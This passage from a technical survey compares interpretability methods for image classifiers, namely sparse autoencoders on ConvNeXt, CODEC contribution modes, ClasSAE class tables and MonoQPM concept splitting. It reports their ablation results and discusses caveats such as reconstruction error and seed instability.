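| Class | Weights | Contribution of the direction | Contribution of the error | Logit |
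|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen | 0.5, 1.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Duck | 1.5, −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.95 |

The error's squared length is only 0.2% of the features' squared length, but the error contributes 23% of the "duck" logit. Researchers who use an autoencoder to explain classes should therefore report the error's effect on the logits as well as the reconstruction quality, and include the error as a term in every explanation.

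### How clean the directions are in an aircraft classifier

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) tested such directions in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network. Sharma trained the network to recognise 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy, then fitted an autoencoder to the 49 cells of its final feature maps. The autoencoder's dictionary had 8,192 directions for 768 channels and explained 99.78% of the variance on test images.

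Sharma picked eight directions that looked interpretable and covered different parts of an aircraft, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. None was perfectly clean; one, for example, responded mainly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s but sometimes to the area around the engine. For three of the eight, the 50 most activating patches all came from a single aircraft family. The rest of the dictionary is probably less clean, since Sharma chose these eight partly for being interpretable.

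Two removal tests gave very different results on the top 50 patches for each direction. One blurred the photograph around the patch, and the other set the direction's activity to zero across the whole feature map.

| Change | Average fall in the correct class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the region around the patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the same size | 1.074 | 4.5% |
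| Remove the direction everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Remove a random direction everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

For the last two rows, Sharma used the network's output on the autoencoder's reconstruction as the baseline, which separates the effect of removing a direction from the effect of the reconstruction error.

The directions therefore identified parts of the image that mattered, but no single direction was necessary for the decision. Blurring a landing gear removes all the information in that region, but when one direction is removed, others may still carry the same evidence. Sharma removed directions only one at a time; removing groups of related directions would show whether a small set is necessary.

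### Decomposing contributions with CODEC

An autoencoder trained on activations can fill much of its dictionary with patterns that don't affect the network's decision. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (March 2026) presented CODEC, which decomposes contributions instead. For each image, CODEC estimates every channel's contribution to the highest logit and sums each channel's contributions over all positions. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on the positive totals. Each "mode" it learns is a group of channels that tend to raise the highest logit together.

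Neuhaus and colleagues also combine contributions into components, but they find separate components for each class. CODEC learns one dictionary for all classes, with three times as many modes as channels, and allows only non-negative entries in each mode.

In ResNet-50, the modes reconstructed the contributions with an average $R^2$ of 0.85 across layers. A similar autoencoder reached 0.84 on activations, so the advantage of contributions isn't a closer fit. The modes also leave 15% of the variance unexplained on average, and using only positive contributions excludes evidence against the predicted class.

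The researchers correlated each mode's activity with the class labels of the ImageNet validation images to see which modes matched classes. The correlations were stronger in layers closer to the output. Contribution modes matched classes better than activation modes did, especially in the middle layers, and better than single channels did.

Part of this advantage comes from CODEC's choice of target. CODEC measures contributions to the top logit, so it uses the network's prediction, though not the true labels. Near the output, the network multiplies the features of any two images it assigns to the same class by the same row of weights, which makes their contributions more alike even if their activations differ. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence than the results of changing the network.

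For the removal test, the researchers ranked channels by their weight in the modes that best matched a class. Disabling 2% of the channels, chosen from the top two modes for "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on others. With only the selected channels left on, the network still recognised black widows but almost nothing else. Across ImageNet classes, contribution modes were more reliable than activation modes for identifying necessary and sufficient channels, and they required disabling fewer channels to remove a class.

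In ResNet-50's last block, 2% would be about 41 channels, which is close to the 50 features per class that Badola and colleagues kept. The keep-only result is hard to interpret without knowing how many other images the network mistook for black widows. The removal result is stronger evidence because accuracy on other classes shows that the damage was class-specific.

The same approach worked for a broader category, dogs. After adding together all the modes that correlated with dogs, the researchers could remove the network's ability to classify them by disabling channels in its last few blocks, while other classes were largely unaffected. CODEC can also decompose the difference between the two highest logits, which avoids the ambiguity of a single logit. The fit remained above 0.85 in the four layers tested.

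### Tying directions to classes with ClasSAE

CODEC matches modes to classes after training, whereas *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, October 2026) trains the autoencoder and the matching together. *ClasSAE* uses image summaries from a transformer version of CLIP, so its numbers may not carry over to convolutional networks.

ClasSAE learns a table $M$ with one row per direction and one column per class. An entry near 1 means that the direction belongs to the class. The table has a limited total to distribute, which prevents every direction from claiming every class. For an image with about $\hat{k}$ active directions, the score for class *c* is the share of them that the class has claimed:

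$$s_c = \frac{1}{\hat{k}}\sum_i p_i\, M_{ic}$$

Here $p_i$ is close to 1 if direction *i* is among the active ones and close to 0 otherwise. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and a higher score for the correct class than for the other classes. It can improve these by changing the table or which directions are active.

The score counts only whether a direction is active, so one strongly active direction can't dominate. Stępień and colleagues proved that, in the simplest version of the method, the best table for a fixed encoder gives a direction to every class that uses it more than a certain amount. Many classes can therefore share a direction if they all use it enough.

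The researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 directions on ImageNet. They compared two ordinary sparse autoencoders. BatchTopK limits the average number of active directions, while the standard sparse autoencoder penalises the size of their activations. For both, the researchers built the class table after training. ClasSAE Hard is a variant of ClasSAE with a simpler rule for passing training signals through the selection.

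| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Table's match to new images | Accuracy using the table | Removal score, 20 directions | Removal score, 600 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 97.3% | 0.410 | 0.2% | 0.450 | 0.051 |
| Standard | 89.9% | 0.555 | 76.0% | 0.428 | 0.432 |
| ClasSAE | 93.4% | 0.822 | 75.0% | 0.082 | 0.513 |
| ClasSAE Hard | 91.0% | 0.847 | 78.9% | 0.064 | 0.517 |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 97.7% | 0.017 | 0.1% | 0.453 | 0.052 |

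The match is the average cosine similarity between the table's rows and those of a table calculated from validation images. It fell almost to zero with shuffled labels, so ClasSAE's tables reflect real classes. ClasSAE's reconstruction is worse than BatchTopK's, and the version with shuffled labels shows that the class information makes it worse, not the extra components.

The accuracy column reflects only one way of using the table. BatchTopK's 0.2% means its table makes a poor classifier, but its directions could still contain plenty of information about classes. The standard autoencoder, whose own training used no labels, got 76.0%, slightly more than the first version of ClasSAE.

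For small per-class sets, the most important scores are the removal scores, which measure how much more disabling a class's directions harms recognition of that class than of others. With 600 directions, ClasSAE did best. With 20, it did far worse than the ordinary autoencoders because it spreads each class over more directions. Its table assigns each direction to 40 classes on average, or about 655 directions per class. ClasSAE makes it easier to find everything connected with a class, but it doesn't produce a list short enough for a person to read.

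### Splitting shared features with MonoQPM

MonoQPM, published in November 2026, starts from a model that already has short lists. A QPM gives each class five features, and MonoQPM splits each feature into the separate concepts that activate it, without retraining the network. For each feature, the method works as follows:

1. Take the correctly classified training images of the classes that use the feature.
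2. Describe each image by how much of each channel's map is active in the earlier layers. Two images can activate the same feature by different routes, and this description captures the difference.
3. Reduce the descriptions to one number per image, chosen to separate the classes as well as possible.
4. Fit one or more bell curves to these numbers. A standard criterion that penalises extra curves decides how many to keep, and each curve becomes a concept.
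5. Assign each class to the concepts that its images tend to belong to.

One feature of a bird model split into a concept for white seabirds and another for sparrows. One species, the parakeet auklet, belonged to both.

When the model classifies a new image, it finds, for each feature, the highest-scoring class that uses it. The model treats a concept of that feature as present if the concept's classes include this one, and sets the feature's other concepts to the value for absence. If a gull outscores every sparrow, for example, the sparrows lose the feature's contribution. The highest-scoring class overall keeps all its contributions, so the prediction never changes.

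Norrenbrock and colleagues judge the split by whether the model rules out wrong classes more effectively. Their measure, fuzziness, is roughly the number of wrong classes in a conformal prediction set, averaged over all possible error rates. They compare MonoQPM with a simple baseline that divides each feature's classes into two groups on average, by how similar the classes' weights are in the original dense network.

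| Dataset | Concepts per feature, MonoQPM | Fuzziness, QPM | Fuzziness, simple split | Fuzziness, MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2.58 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Cars | 2.38 | 1.92 | 1.39 | 1.47 |
| Birds and cars | 2.64 | 3.82 | 2.71 | 2.69 |
| ImageNet | 4.93 | 20.46 | 17.03 | 16.45 |

On ImageNet, prediction sets that contained the correct class 88% of the time were 34% smaller than QPM's. In the mixture of birds and cars, none of the ResNet-50's concepts combined the two. This is a good check because the method isn't given the dataset each class came from, though birds and cars are unusually easy to separate.

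The simple split did about as well on the three smaller datasets, so the gain doesn't depend on finding exactly the right concepts. But the simple split usually made the model's probabilities slightly worse, while MonoQPM left them almost unchanged. MonoQPM was less successful with a transformer that doesn't use ReLU, where one of the two versions of fuzziness increased slightly.

The rule for deciding which concept is present weakens the explanation because it uses the classes' scores, which the unsplit feature has already helped to determine. Saying that the "white seabird" concept is present therefore partly restates that the model scored a gull higher than a sparrow. The split also gives people more to inspect. The bird model has about 129 concepts instead of 50 features, and the ImageNet model has about 247.

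### Different dictionaries for the same network

Two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different directions. Stępień and colleagues cite studies in which changing the random seed produced substantially different sets of directions, and in which autoencoders didn't produce a single set of basic units. If so, a direction called "landing gear" may partly result from one particular training run, and a per-class list made from another run could look quite different.

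CODEC found almost identical results with different seeds, but it first added together all the modes that correlated with each class. If a concept was one mode in one run and two in another, that total would be the same. The result suggests that the group of channels behind a class is stable, but its division into modes may not be. Sparse output layers have the same problem when they select between near-duplicate features. Before naming individual directions, researchers should repeat the training and keep the directions that recur.

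A larger dictionary also makes it easier to describe each image with few directions. In the extreme case of neural collapse, the features of every image lie at the mean of its class, so a dictionary containing the 1,000 class means can reconstruct the features of any ImageNet photograph with one active direction. That direction accounts for the whole logit, but we learn only which class the network chose.

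The number of active directions is therefore informative only if the size of the dictionary is also known. CODEC's dictionary for ResNet-50's last block has 6,144 modes, three times the number of features it is meant to simplify. In the CODEC experiments, larger dictionaries produced more modes that correlated with classes, but together these modes matched the classes no better, so the researchers concluded that the extra modes were mostly redundant.

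Using class labels in training can produce class detectors again even when the dictionary is small, but the objection that such detectors merely restate the prediction then applies again too. ClasSAE rewards directions for being active in the right classes, and MonoQPM separates a feature's images by class. Neither method produces just one direction per class. In MonoQPM, about 20 bird species share each feature, and an average of at least seven still share each concept.

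A direction shared by several classes is more likely to detect a pattern rather than a class, but if the classes are similar, it may still detect the group they belong to, as when seven gull classes share a direction that detects gulls. Sharma's autoencoder was trained without class labels, but three of its eight chosen directions were each most strongly activated by patches from only one aircraft family. Training without labels therefore doesn't solve the problem, and people still have to examine what in the image activates each direction.
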